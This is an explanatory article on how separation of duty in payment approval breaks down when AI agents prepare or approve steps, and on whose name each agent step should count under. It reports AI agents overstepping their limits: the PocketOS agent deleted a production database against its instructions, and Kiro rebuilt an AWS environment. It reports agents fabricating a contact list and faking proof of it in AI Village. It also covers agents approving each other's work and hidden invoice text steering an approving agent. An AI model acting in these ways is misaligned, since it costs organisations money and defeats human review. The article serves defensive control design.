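# Attributing AI agents' actions to people under separation of duty

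## What is separation of duty, and who counts as a party?

Separation of duty is a control in accounting and computer security that requires different people to take certain steps of one transaction, such as preparing a payment and approving it. It is also called the "two-man rule" or the "four-eyes policy" (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016, *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*). Businesses used it long before they had computers, when a signature on a form was usually enough to show who had done what. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, can now take some of these steps on a person's behalf. A system that enforces separation of duty then has to decide whom to attribute each step to.

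### One payment, two people

A company is about to pay $48,000 to a supplier it has never used. Alice, who works in accounts payable, prepares the payment by entering the supplier's name, its bank details and the amount, and attaching the invoice. Bob, a finance manager, examines what she has entered and either approves it or sends it back. The payment system releases the money only after Bob approves. Everything from Alice's first entry to the release is one transaction.

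If Alice could take both steps, she could invent a supplier, enter her own bank account and collect the $48,000. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) explains the control with nearly the same example. A person who both creates and approves purchase orders can easily approve a phony one and pocket the money. If two people split the steps, they can still commit the fraud, but they have to conspire, and a conspiracy is much more likely to be discovered.

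Separation of duty also protects against honest mistakes. Alice may have mistyped a digit of the account number, or believed a forged invoice from an outsider. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes a general version of the idea among its eight design principles. According to Simon and Zurko, Saltzer and Schroeder credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with the observation behind it, that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

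All of this assumes that Bob judges for himself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a hundred payments to new suppliers carries a wrong account number, and that Bob catches nine in ten of these by checking each payment against the supplier's own records. Then one payment in a thousand goes out with a wrong number. If Bob instead trusts that Alice has checked, one in a hundred does, even though two people have signed. Software can establish that the approver is not the preparer, but it is much harder to establish that the approver read the invoice, or that the two have not agreed to split the money. David Clark and David Wilson, whose 1987 paper on commercial security did much to bring separation of duty into computing, proposed a partial safeguard against such agreements. As Simon and Zurko describe it, the person who performs a step is chosen at random, so conspirators cannot count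 on being paired. Most systems, though, take different identities as a sign of independent judgment.

### Static, dynamic and history-based forms

Clark and Wilson treated separation of duty as one of the two main mechanisms against fraud and error, and divided each process into steps for different people to perform. In their model, a security administrator drew up by hand a fixed list of who could run which step. This is close to what later authors call static separation of duty, in which nobody may ever hold two mutually exclusive roles. In the example, Alice is the preparer, Bob is the approver, and no employee holds both roles.

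The static form is easy to check, since the system only has to look at the list of roles when an administrator changes it. It is also rigid. Bob could not prepare a payment even on a day when Alice was ill and another manager was free to approve it. Simon and Zurko consider the static form impractical because people in real organizations often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

Dynamic separation of duty lets one person hold both roles and restricts how that person uses them. The simplest variant only forbids having both roles active at the same time. This is weak on its own, because Alice could prepare the payment, log out, log back in as an approver and approve it. The company wants a rule about this particular payment, which requires the system to record who has already worked on it.

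Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, supplied such a memory by attaching to each record an expression that constrains the steps people can take on it. As people take the steps, the expression turns into a history, which the system uses to enforce the separation. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gave the example of a check. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the check. Once Tom has prepared the voucher, his name replaces the word "clerk" in the first step. If he later tries to issue the same check, the system finds his name in the history and blocks him, but he can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared. Sandhu based the model on paper forms, which carry their signatures from desk to desk. A database usually keeps a record in one place and the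 log of who changed it in another, so Sandhu proposed putting the relevant part of the log back into the record.

Simon and Zurko named this family of rules history-based separation of duty. Under their definition, a person may hold roles that cover a whole task but may not perform all of its actions on the same object. This is somewhat looser than Sandhu's version, because it would let one person take two steps of a three-step task, while Sandhu required three distinct people. For a payment with two steps, both versions forbid the person who prepared it from approving it. From here on, history-based separation of duty means any rule that permits or refuses a step based on who took the earlier steps of the same transaction. The enforcement point is the component that permits or refuses the step before it takes effect. Here it is the part of the payment system that compares the name on the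 approval with the name on the preparation.

### Rules about people, checks on accounts

Strictly speaking, the names it compares belong to principals. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person's account, an account that a program runs under or, today, an AI agent's identity. Their glossary defines a protection group as a principal that several individuals use. If Alice and Bob shared such an account, the history would show the same name twice, and nobody could tell from it whether one person or two had handled the payment.

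The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996), a founding paper on systems that grant permissions through job roles, warns that separation controls "break down" when one individual has two user identifiers. Suppose Alice has an everyday account and another left over from an earlier job on the approvals team. She prepares the $48,000 payment under the first and approves it under the second. The enforcement point works as designed: it compares the two account names, finds them different and releases the payment.

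Sandhu and colleagues relied on organizations to keep a one-to-one match between identifiers and human beings, outside the software. Simon and Zurko proposed giving the software the information it needs. Administrators should be able to group all the principals that belong to one user and write the rule over the groups, because duties have to be separate "between users, not just principals". This works only as well as the company's list of who owns which account, and it assumes that every account has one obvious owner.

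Separation of duty is also hard to maintain when someone is away. If Bob goes on holiday for two weeks, someone else has to approve payments. *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation* (2003) lists vacations among the ordinary reasons for acting on another user's behalf, and warns that people who cannot arrange this may come to see security as a hindrance and bypass it. But if Bob gives his approval rights to Alice, she holds both roles, which violates the static rule.

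Schaad, in *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model* (2001), simulated such a case in a department that processes cheques. An accountant prepares each cheque, a supervisor signs it and a clerk dispatches it. One employee was both accountant and clerk, which the department might tolerate when short of staff. Under the initial set-up, this employee could not have gained the power to sign through any ordinary activity. Then the supervisor delegated his role to this employee, who could now prepare, sign and dispatch a cheque alone. Schaad concluded that roles need to be checked at every handover as well as when the system is set up.

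A history-based rule works better here, provided that Alice approves under her own name. The history already lists her as the preparer, so the enforcement point blocks her approval. Sandhu wrote in 1990 that supervisors standing in for absent clerks may prepare a voucher, but the system must then stop them from approving it. Without such a check, Sandhu wrote, letting senior staff take on junior roles would be "extremely dangerous".

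But even a complete history can mislead. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes a company in which one treasurer must prepare each check and another must approve it. A treasurer who is unable to work may transfer the role to a clerk. A dishonest treasurer transfers the role to an accomplice, who prepares a check, then takes the role back and approves the check. The history satisfies the rule because it shows two users who each held the treasurer role when they acted, but the company had entrusted only one of them with the job. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a group of users must not be able to pass rights among themselves to complete a task they could not otherwise complete.

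There is also a precedent for changing the name on a step after the fact. Sandhu considered a supervisor who prepares a voucher during the clerks' lunch break and then finds no other supervisor free to approve it. A returning clerk could take over the attribution of the first step, leaving the data as entered, and the supervisor could then approve the voucher. Sandhu credits Nash and Poland with comparing this to crossing out a signature on a document and having someone else sign, which makes the second signatory responsible. The organization thus chooses to let one person type the voucher and another answer for it. Whether this preserves the control depends on the clerk actually examining the voucher before taking it over, and the changed name in the record cannot show whether that happened.

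### When an AI agent takes the step

Two terms from internet security help to describe what happens when one party acts for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard for the digital credentials that services pass to one another, distinguish delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the party that acts keeps its own identity, and it is explicit that it acts for someone else. In impersonation, it becomes indistinguishable from the person whose rights it uses. (Research on access control, including the work of Schaad and of Wang and colleagues, often says "delegation" for any handing-over of rights. Here the word has the narrower sense.)

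If Bob gives Alice his password while he is on holiday, she can impersonate him. The history then records her actions as Bob's, so a history-based rule lets her approve her own payment. If she logs in as herself and the system records that she acts for Bob, that is delegation. The enforcement point then has both names and can refuse the approval, provided someone has decided which name counts.

Now suppose Alice asks an AI agent to get the new supplier paid. She is the agent's invoking user, the person whose request it acts on. A third employee, Olga, is its operator. She deployed it by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the payment system and choosing the account it runs under. The agent may work through Alice's own login, or it may have an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent rather than to a person. Ping Identity's *Token Exchange with Delegation in the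 Agentic Era*, a vendor's article for developers, reports that such systems have made delegation a widely discussed topic.

Some older papers touched on this situation. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues defined a user as a human being, noting that the concept could be extended to "intelligent autonomous agents" but keeping to humans for simplicity. Sandhu's 1990 paper had gone further, briefly discussing programs that make the approval decision themselves. Some had argued that one program could then do everything, so long as its programmer was not the person who used it. Sandhu disagreed, arguing that preparation, approval and issue should remain three programs and that no one programmer should be able to modify all three. Under this approach, the separation moves from the people who run the steps to the people who write, maintain and install the software.

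That argument points to Olga for the $48,000 payment. But Sandhu had in mind programs with a fixed decision procedure, such as checking that a vendor had delivered on a purchase order. The actions of Alice's agent depend on both Olga's configuration and Alice's requests, and the language model may select a course of action that neither woman specified.

Alice has prepared the payment, and her agent opens the approval screen and clicks "approve". If the approval counts as Alice's, it is self-approval, meaning approval by the person who initiated the transaction, whether directly or through an agent, and the enforcement point should refuse it. If it counts as the agent's own, the history shows two different principals and the payment goes out, although no second person has looked at the invoice. If it counts as Olga's, the history shows two people, although Olga may never have heard of the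 supplier. Simon and Zurko's remedy of grouping accounts by owner doesn't resolve this, because it requires already knowing whether the agent's account belongs with Alice's, with Olga's, or on its own. A company that lets agents take such steps therefore needs an attribution rule, which is a rule for deciding which person or people an agent's step is attributed to.

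## How can one person fill both roles through an agent?

There are six patterns in which a payment can pass a two-person check even though two people may not have judged it. In the simplest, Alice prepares a payment and her agent clicks "approve". Companies already use agents to handle payments. According to the technology news site The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices. All six patterns come from ordinary decisions about who may invoke an agent, which account it runs under and who configures it, and none requires a stolen password.

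In the table, a person has judged the payment if they looked at its supplier, invoice and amount and decided that the money should go out.

| Pattern | Who prepares | Who approves | People who judged the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Alice's agent | One (Alice) |
| 2 | Alice's agent, at her request | Alice | One (Alice) |
| 3 | An agent that Alice invoked | Another agent that Alice invoked | One at most (Alice) |
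| 4 | A shared agent, for Alice | The same agent, for Bob | Two if Bob decided on this payment, otherwise one |
| 5 | An agent that Olga configured | Another agent that Olga configured | Between none and two |
| 6 | Alice | Bob's agent, and Bob never looks | One (Alice) |

### Alice on both sides

In Pattern 1, the plain case of self-approval, Alice prepares the payment and her agent approves it. A history-based rule blocks this if the agent runs under Alice's login. But if the company has given the agent its own identity with approval rights, the log lists Alice and, say, "finance-agent-3", and the payment goes through. This resembles the case of the employee with a forgotten second account, except that the company created this second account on purpose.

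A rule that requires two different principals can still let one person fill both roles through an agent. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, requires that the principal who publishes a draft differ from the principal who wrote it. The system checks this in the API that changes a document's status, so tampering with the user interface cannot bypass it. But Alice and finance-agent-3 pass this check if the system lists them as separate principals.

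Telling the agent to leave approvals to Bob is not a reliable fix either. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed three language models to get explicit approval before any dangerous computer operation, then ran each model on 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. That figure is higher than it would otherwise be because Jing counts an unanswered request for confirmation as permission. Still, one model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval it was supposed to get, and an agent could treat Alice's "get this paid" the same way.

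Pattern 2 reverses the order. Alice gives her agent an invoice and asks it to set up the payment, the agent fills in the form, and Alice reviews and approves it. She needs approval rights for this, which she might have while covering for Bob. If the agent has its own identity, the log lists an agent as preparer and a human as approver, which looks like sensible human oversight. Alice's check has some value, since she may notice that the agent misread a digit. But she chose the supplier and provided the invoice. If she invented the supplier, or believed a forged invoice, she will approve the payment for the same reason she requested it. This is self-approval, and an auditor could see it only if the log recorded her request as well as the agent's entry.

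In pattern 3, Alice invokes one agent to prepare the payment and another to approve it. The log may show only the two agents' identities and not her name. If she forwarded the invoice without reading it, no person has reviewed the payment.

This resembles a design in Microsoft's guidance on AI agents, which, Jing reports, suggests using several agents where compliance rules call for a boundary, such as one agent that prepares financial transactions and another that validates them. Whether this design separates duties between people depends on who can send work to the validating agent. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, humans cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a variant in which an agent without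 the necessary permission configures and launches another agent to take the step. An agent that Alice told to get the supplier paid could do this without her arranging it.

The approving agent might still catch some of the preparing agent's errors, but Reid and colleagues collect evidence that agents are weak checks on one another. They cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agreement between two agents is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it may seem. Agents may also accept what other agents give them without checking it. In mid-2025, in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look the list up, that agent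 created an empty file with a fitting name, which the agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

The agents in AI Village ran on models from different companies, so mixing models did not prevent the error. In the payment example, an approving agent that checks the company's records for the supplier could find the entry the preparing agent made a minute earlier. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but even a very good approving agent would not add a second person to the process.

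### One agent or one operator on both sides

In pattern 4, the finance team shares a single agent, which prepares the payment for Alice and later approves it for Bob. If the agent takes every step under its own identity, the log shows the same name twice and a history-based rule blocks the payment, even if Bob read the invoice and told the agent to approve it. If the agent uses Alice's login to prepare the payment and Bob's to approve it, the log shows two people and the payment goes out, even if Bob never asked for anything. Comparing names can therefore block a payment Bob approved or allow one he didn't. The check needs to establish whether Bob decided on this payment and the agent merely passed on his decision, but neither log records that.

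Reid and colleagues list agents with several users among the ways in which organizations lose track of the person behind an action. The record-keeping is at fault when the system doesn't note which user the agent was serving on each task. The language model is a poor substitute for such a record. Most models are trained to deal with one user at a time, and according to Reid and colleagues, a model that handles several people's requests in one context has no reliable way of tracking which information belongs to whom. They cite an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarized meetings between several parties and leaked private information roughly 40 percent of the time, despite explicit instructions on privacy. The experiment did not involve approvals, but if Alice's remark that the supplier is fine is in the text the agent reads when it acts for Bob, the agent may well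 treat it as Bob's view.

In pattern 5, Alice invokes the preparing agent and Bob invokes the approving agent, but Olga wrote the instructions for both and connected both to the payment system. The log may show Alice and Bob, or two agents, but it is unlikely to show Olga, who finished her work before this payment existed. This is not self-approval, because Olga did not initiate the payment. If Alice and Bob each examine the invoice, two people have judged it. But if both agents start automatically when an invoice arrives, nobody has judged that invoice, because Olga only decided how the agents should handle payments in general.

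A shared operator is a problem because one mistake can make both steps fail. Suppose Olga points both agents to the same internal file for suppliers' bank details. The approving agent then catches none of the errors in that file, because it checks the payment against the same file the preparing agent copied from. A dishonest operator could cause the same failure deliberately, which is the danger Sandhu's 1990 limit on programmers was meant to prevent.

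Dividing the work among more programs still leaves one person operating all of them. Jing tested a design in which a planner drafts actions, a gate decides whether to allow them, an executor carries them out and an auditor reviews the record. The full design, which also includes a sandbox that restricts what the agent can change on the computer, reduced the success rate of attacks from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. But Jing assumes that the adversary is the agent, or someone who has subverted it, and that this adversary cannot alter the gate or its rules. That assumption does not cover Olga if she writes both the agent's instructions and the gate's rules.

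### Two names and one judgment

In pattern 6, Alice prepares the payment herself. Bob has told his agent to approve any payment that comes with a matching invoice, and the agent approves this one while he is in a meeting. The log lists either Alice and Bob or Alice and Bob's agent, and a history-based rule accepts either pair. Alice is the only person who has judged the payment, even though this is not self-approval, because she neither invoked nor configured the agent that approved it.

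Bob can also drift into this pattern without ever deciding to hand over the job. At first he might read each invoice himself, then only the agent's summaries, and finally just click "yes" when the agent asks. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a high volume of requests come to trust automated output too much and approve by reflex. They recommend that organizations track how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they overrule it, and that they slip known errors into the queue to see whether anyone catches them. These measures could reveal that Bob has stopped reading, which the names in the log cannot. (Whether a company may knowingly let an agent take Bob's place is a separate question.)

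### The confused deputy

Several of the patterns can arise from a fault that security researchers call the confused deputy, in which a program with special privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the name in describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files there, which included the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

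The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, with no way to specify which one it was using. The compiler needed its own permission to write the statistics, but it should have written the debugging output only where the customer was allowed to write.

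Alice's agent is likewise a confused deputy in pattern 1 if it has approval rights that she lacks. She makes the request, and the payment system checks only whether the agent may approve. The approving agent in pattern 3 can also be a confused deputy, as can the shared agent in pattern 4 when Alice's request leads it to use Bob's rights. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how privileges pass from one agent to another with a request in this way, creating a permission in practice that is not defined in any authorization system.

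Language models make the fault more likely. A model may act on any text that reads like an instruction, whereas the compiler acted on a file name in a fixed place in a command. Reid and colleagues note that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Pattern 6 can therefore also become a confused deputy problem. If Bob's agent takes a comment on the invoice as an instruction to approve, whoever wrote the comment is using Bob's authority.

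Tymshare's first repair was a command that let the compiler "switch hats", or state whose authority it was using. A request to write to the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. This became unwieldy when some programs needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. Similarly, an agent working for Alice would receive only rights that Alice can pass on, so it could not approve if she could not. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar approach, narrowing permissions at each handover and checking authority again before each privileged action.

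These repairs would not stop all six patterns. If Alice has approval rights while she covers for Bob, her agent in pattern 1 and Alice herself in pattern 2 both approve with authority that is hers. The system can refuse those approvals only by checking who started the payment. In pattern 5, both agents use rights that the company meant them to have, and in pattern 6, Bob gave his agent its rights willingly.

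### The AWS interruption of December 2025

A disputed incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, shows an agent acting without a second person's approval, although it involved software changes, not a payment. In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported on it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and the agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it.

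The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the "operator", the engineer using them, and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The technology news site Techzine attributes both points to Amazon employees.

Amazon quickly published a rebuttal. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It called the interruption brief, without stating how long it lasted. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second such event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told the news site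 GeekWire that the event in question had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. (In March 2026, Amazon disputed further reporting on outages of its shopping site, which were separate incidents.)

The two accounts differ mainly on whether the AI tool was to blame. Amazon's rebuttal does not contradict the report that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon also lists mandatory peer review for access to production (the systems customers use) among the safeguards it added afterward, which suggests that the engineer could previously get such access without review. If Amazon is right that a manual change could have done the same damage, an engineer typing the commands would have faced no second reviewer either.

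The evidence therefore suggests that a second approval was missing. Neither the press accounts nor Amazon's reply describes disguised self-approval, in which the system would have required another person's approval but accepted one that came from the engineer or Kiro. Kiro's default request for authorization would not have supplied the missing reviewer, because it goes to the person using the tool. If the engineer had confirmed it, an agent would have proposed a change and its own user would have approved it, which is pattern 2. Amazon's reply does not make clear whether Kiro requested authorization in this case.

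Peer review would close the gap if the peer must be another person. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the new rule covers production access for agents. If an engineer's own agent could serve as the peer, the rule would permit pattern 1.

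## Should an agent's step count as the user's, the operator's or its own?

None of these three answers works for all six patterns. If an agent's step counts as the invoking user's (the user rule), the payment system blocks Alice when she is behind both steps, but its check leaves out Olga. If the step counts as the operator's (the operator rule), the check includes Olga, but the system blocks a lot of honest work. If the step counts as the agent's own (the agent rule), Alice can approve her own payment through an agent. A combined rule, which attributes a step to everyone able to determine its outcome, works better if the company is careful about when it counts an operator as one of those people.

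These are rules for counting people. Whether Alice is legally responsible for what her agent did is a separate question.

### The case for the user

The argument for the user rule is that the agent carries out Alice's wish with her authority. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, recommends treating an agent as an outsider to the company's systems, with the same access as the user it represents, and concludes that agents, "from a security standpoint", are the user. In its example, a web shop customer talks the agent into asking for a neighbor's orders, and the request fails because the customer could not see those orders either.

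Readers of the post objected that an agent can do damage that its user could do but never would, such as by following instructions hidden in a product review. The author replied that this is a risk to the user, not to the system. The bank has no problem if a caller posing as a grandson persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards, but it has one if the caller fools a bank teller. One reader still worried about users who are inside the system, such as a bank representative. Alice is such a user, because a mistake by her agent costs her employer $48,000.

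The objection matters less for counting how many people took part than for security in general. Attributing the preparation to Alice means only that someone else has to approve it, not that she intended everything in it. If a forged invoice leads her agent to enter a criminal's bank details, the payment still goes to Bob for approval. The user rule is weaker at the approval step, because it attributes the approval to Bob even if hidden text in the invoice misled his agent.

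Companies have already met pattern 3 with software robots, which are simpler than agents and repeat a fixed series of clicks and entries. A personal post on the blog site of the software company SAP (2021) describes an employee who takes two conflicting steps by supplying data to two robots. One robot reopens an accounting period that the company had closed, and the other enters a fraudulent transaction in it. The post's author recommends analyzing the employee's access and the robots' access together.

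### The case for the operator

Alice's request may be one sentence about one payment. Olga's instructions apply to every payment and determine what the agent checks, which files it reads and when it must ask a person. Suppose the agent may approve payments below $10,000 on its own. If Olga raises that limit to $50,000, the $48,000 payment no longer reaches a human approver.

COSO publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its accounting guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as critical configuration. It calls for each AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change the tool and is accountable for the results.

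*Managing Bots* (Hajjar and Clapman, 2019) proposed checking software robots by owner. A conflict exists if an employee's own access clashes with that of a robot they own, or if they own two robots whose access clashes. Most access-management tools at the time could not detect either case. Such a check would flag Olga as soon as she took charge of both the preparing and the approving agent, before any payment existed. NHIMG, a website about the identities of software and AI agents, adds that even when a human gives the approval, a design may still violate separation of duty if one operator can influence both the request and the criteria for approving it.

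However, the word "owner" can mean different things. Microsoft's identity system for agents distinguishes owners, who can change an agent's settings and credentials, from sponsors, who are accountable for its purpose and can disable it but not reconfigure it. Applying the operator rule requires identifying the owner, but Microsoft requires only a sponsor when a company creates an agent identity, and it lets another program serve as the owner. A payment system that looked up the person responsible for an agent might therefore find someone who could not have changed what the agent did.

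### The case for the agent itself

Olga wrote the instructions weeks ago and Alice made a short request, but the agent worked out the steps, which is one reason to treat it as an actor in its own right. More practically, doing so keeps logs clean and permissions narrow.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) objects to agents that impersonate people, because nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving an agent its own identity, so that logs show when it acted, and its own permissions, limited to its tasks. It also advises companies to block agents from taking on any role meant for humans. Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* similarly recommends that companies treat agents as identities in their own right, not as extensions of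 the people who deploy them.

Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026) illustrates the case for narrow permissions with an incident from April 2026. A coding agent was doing routine work for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token with enough permissions and deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions without approval. Auth0 blames the decision to give an agent a human operator's access and rely on written instructions to restrain it.

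AWS, Okta and Auth0 sell identity management tools, but their arguments about logs and permissions are sound whoever supplies the tools. Those arguments do not show that an agent should count as a second person. Some vendors come closer to claiming this when they describe separation of duty. LoginRadius' *Separation of Duties for AI Agent Workflows Explained* requires that no single agent control an entire high-risk workflow. Alice would meet that requirement by invoking one agent to prepare her payment and another to approve it.

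Zof's *Separation of Duties for AI Agents* (2025) is stricter. Zof wants humans to authorize dangerous changes and requires the approver to differ from whatever proposed the change. This would stop Alice's agent from approving her payment. But if the agent proposes the payment at Alice's request and she authorizes it herself, as in pattern 2, the proposer and the approver differ and the payment goes out. Zof also argues that a proposer's opinion of its own work is not independent evidence. That counts against allowing the payment, because Alice chose the supplier and is no more independent than her agent.

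### Everyone able to determine the outcome

Under the combined rule, the payment system lists the people who could determine each step and refuses the approval if anyone is on both lists. Alice is on the list for any step that she takes or has an agent take. Olga is on the list for any step taken by an agent that she configured. Each list must also contain at least one person. Otherwise two agents running unattended could pass, because two empty lists have no names in common.

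Wang and colleagues proposed something similar for employees who lend each other their roles. For each step, their system records both the person who performed it and the person whose role made it possible, whom they call the source. A company can choose between two checks, and the system refuses a step that fails the chosen one. The looser check requires only that the two steps have different sources. The stricter one also requires that they have different performers and that neither performer is the other step's source.

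Suppose a bank employee lends her role to a colleague, who uses it for one step and his own role for the next. The looser check allows this because the roles come from different people, while the stricter check blocks it because the colleague performed both steps. Wang and colleagues proved that the looser check is enough to stop a group from gaining power by lending roles among its members. They describe the choice between the two checks as a trade-off between flexibility and security.

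Neither check is enough for agents. If Alice's agent uses her rights, she is the source and both checks catch pattern 1. But if the agent has approval rights of its own, as it might under AWS's recommendation, it is both the performer and the source of the approval. The names then differ in all four comparisons, so the payment goes out. The combined rule therefore has to trace who made the request as well as whose permission the agent used.

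It also needs a clear definition of "determine". Alice influences Bob when she shows him an invoice, but he can refuse, so she does not determine his approval. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) approach this more exactly by looking for the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome, meaning groups that would fail if any member dropped out. In their banking example, a case handler who can pay a client directly is a group of one. If a reviewer has to approve the payment, the smallest group has two members. In these terms, separation of duty requires that no single person can get the $48,000 released. Alice can do so in pattern 1, and Olga may be able to in pattern 5.

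### How the rules handle the six patterns

The table assumes that Olga operates every agent, that each agent has its own identity, and that the payment system can identify who invoked each agent. "Caught" means the rule blocks a payment that fewer than two people judged, "missed" means it lets such a payment through, and "wrongly blocked" means it blocks a payment that two people judged.

| Pattern | User rule | Operator rule | Agent rule | Combined rule |
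|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice prepares, her agent approves | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 2. Alice's agent prepares, she approves | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 3. Alice invokes both agents | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 4. One agent serves Alice, then Bob | Missed if Bob did not decide | Caught if Bob did not decide, wrongly blocked if he did | Caught if Bob did not decide, wrongly blocked if he did | Caught if Bob did not decide, wrongly blocked if he did |
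| 5. Olga configured both agents | Missed unless Alice and Bob both judged | Caught, but wrongly blocked if Alice and Bob both judged | Missed unless Alice and Bob both judged | Caught, but wrongly blocked if Alice and Bob both judged |
| 6. Alice prepares, Bob's agent approves unseen | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually missed |

The user rule catches patterns 1 to 3 because Alice is behind both steps. In pattern 3 this works only if the record keeps her name when one agent passes work to another. The rule misses pattern 5 because it compares Alice with Bob and doesn't check Olga. It wrongly blocks no payments in the table, but it could in practice. Suppose Alice routinely starts the approving agent, which then shows the payment to Bob and waits for his answer. The system has to treat Bob's answer as the approval, or it will block a payment that he read and accepted.

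The operator rule misses patterns 1 and 2 because it attributes one step to Alice and the other to Olga, who are different people. It catches pattern 3 only because Olga happens to run both agents. If another team ran the approving agent, Alice could use the two agents to get her payment through. When one team deploys every agent, the rule also blocks every payment for which Alice and Bob both use an agent, however carefully they read the invoice. A company could appoint a second team to run the approving agents, much as Sandhu wanted to keep any one programmer from modifying all the programs in a process. A bank might manage this, but it would be hard for a firm where only one person knows how to configure agents.

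The agent rule blocks only pattern 4, and it provides no way to determine whether Bob decided. It blocks that pattern only if the shared agent keeps one identity. Auth0 describes applications that create agent identities on demand, some for a single task. If the finance team's agent received a new identity for each task, it would count as two different agents under the rule, and the payment would go through.

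All four rules have trouble with pattern 6. Bob is a different person from Alice and could have refused the payment, but he didn't use that power, and a list of people who could have decided doesn't show who did. The combined rule, taken literally, could catch one version of this pattern. If Bob's agent approves any payment with a matching invoice, and Alice supplies the invoice, she can get the money released on her own, so she belongs on both lists. But the payment system would need information about what Bob's agent checks, which a log of names doesn't contain.

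### When does an operator count?

One objection to the combined rule is that it covers too many people. Olga can affect what both agents do, but so can the administrator of the payment system, the staff who maintain the supplier records and the company that trained the language model. If all of them count, hardly any payment will have two lists without a name in common. Companies did not apply separation of duty this way before they had agents. A database administrator might have been able to alter any payment record, but the company dealt with that risk by restricting and monitoring the administrator, without treating them as a party to every payment.

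The reply is to count an operator only if she can steer the individual decision, meaning that she can get a particular payment prepared or approved as she chooses, without anyone else's agreement. Olga has this power if she can instruct the agent to approve anything from a certain supplier, but an instruction to compare every invoice with a purchase order does not by itself give it to her, because it affects all payments. If Olga has no such power, the lists for pattern 5 contain only Alice and Bob, and the payment they both examined goes through. The result for pattern 4 improves in the same way if Bob made the decision, but if he did not, the rule now fails to catch the payment.

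Whether Olga has this power depends largely on how the company controls changes to its agents. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024) recommend in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* that the people who develop and test a change to a software robot not be able to put it into production. Automation Anywhere's *Enterprise 11*, a system for running such robots, separates the people who create robots from the people who run them. With similar controls, Olga could not add a line about one supplier unless a colleague approved it.

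The colleague needs to review the agent's existing instructions as well as new changes. Freezing the agent's configuration while a payment is open is not enough, because Olga could have written the line about the supplier months earlier.

Even a careful review gives less assurance for an AI agent than for a software robot. A reviewer can read a robot's whole script, but an agent's steps, as Auth0 notes, are decided while it runs and depend on what it reads. Suppose the reviewer accepts a harmless-looking instruction to follow any notes in the supplier file. If Olga can edit that file, she can later add a note telling the agent to approve a certain payment.

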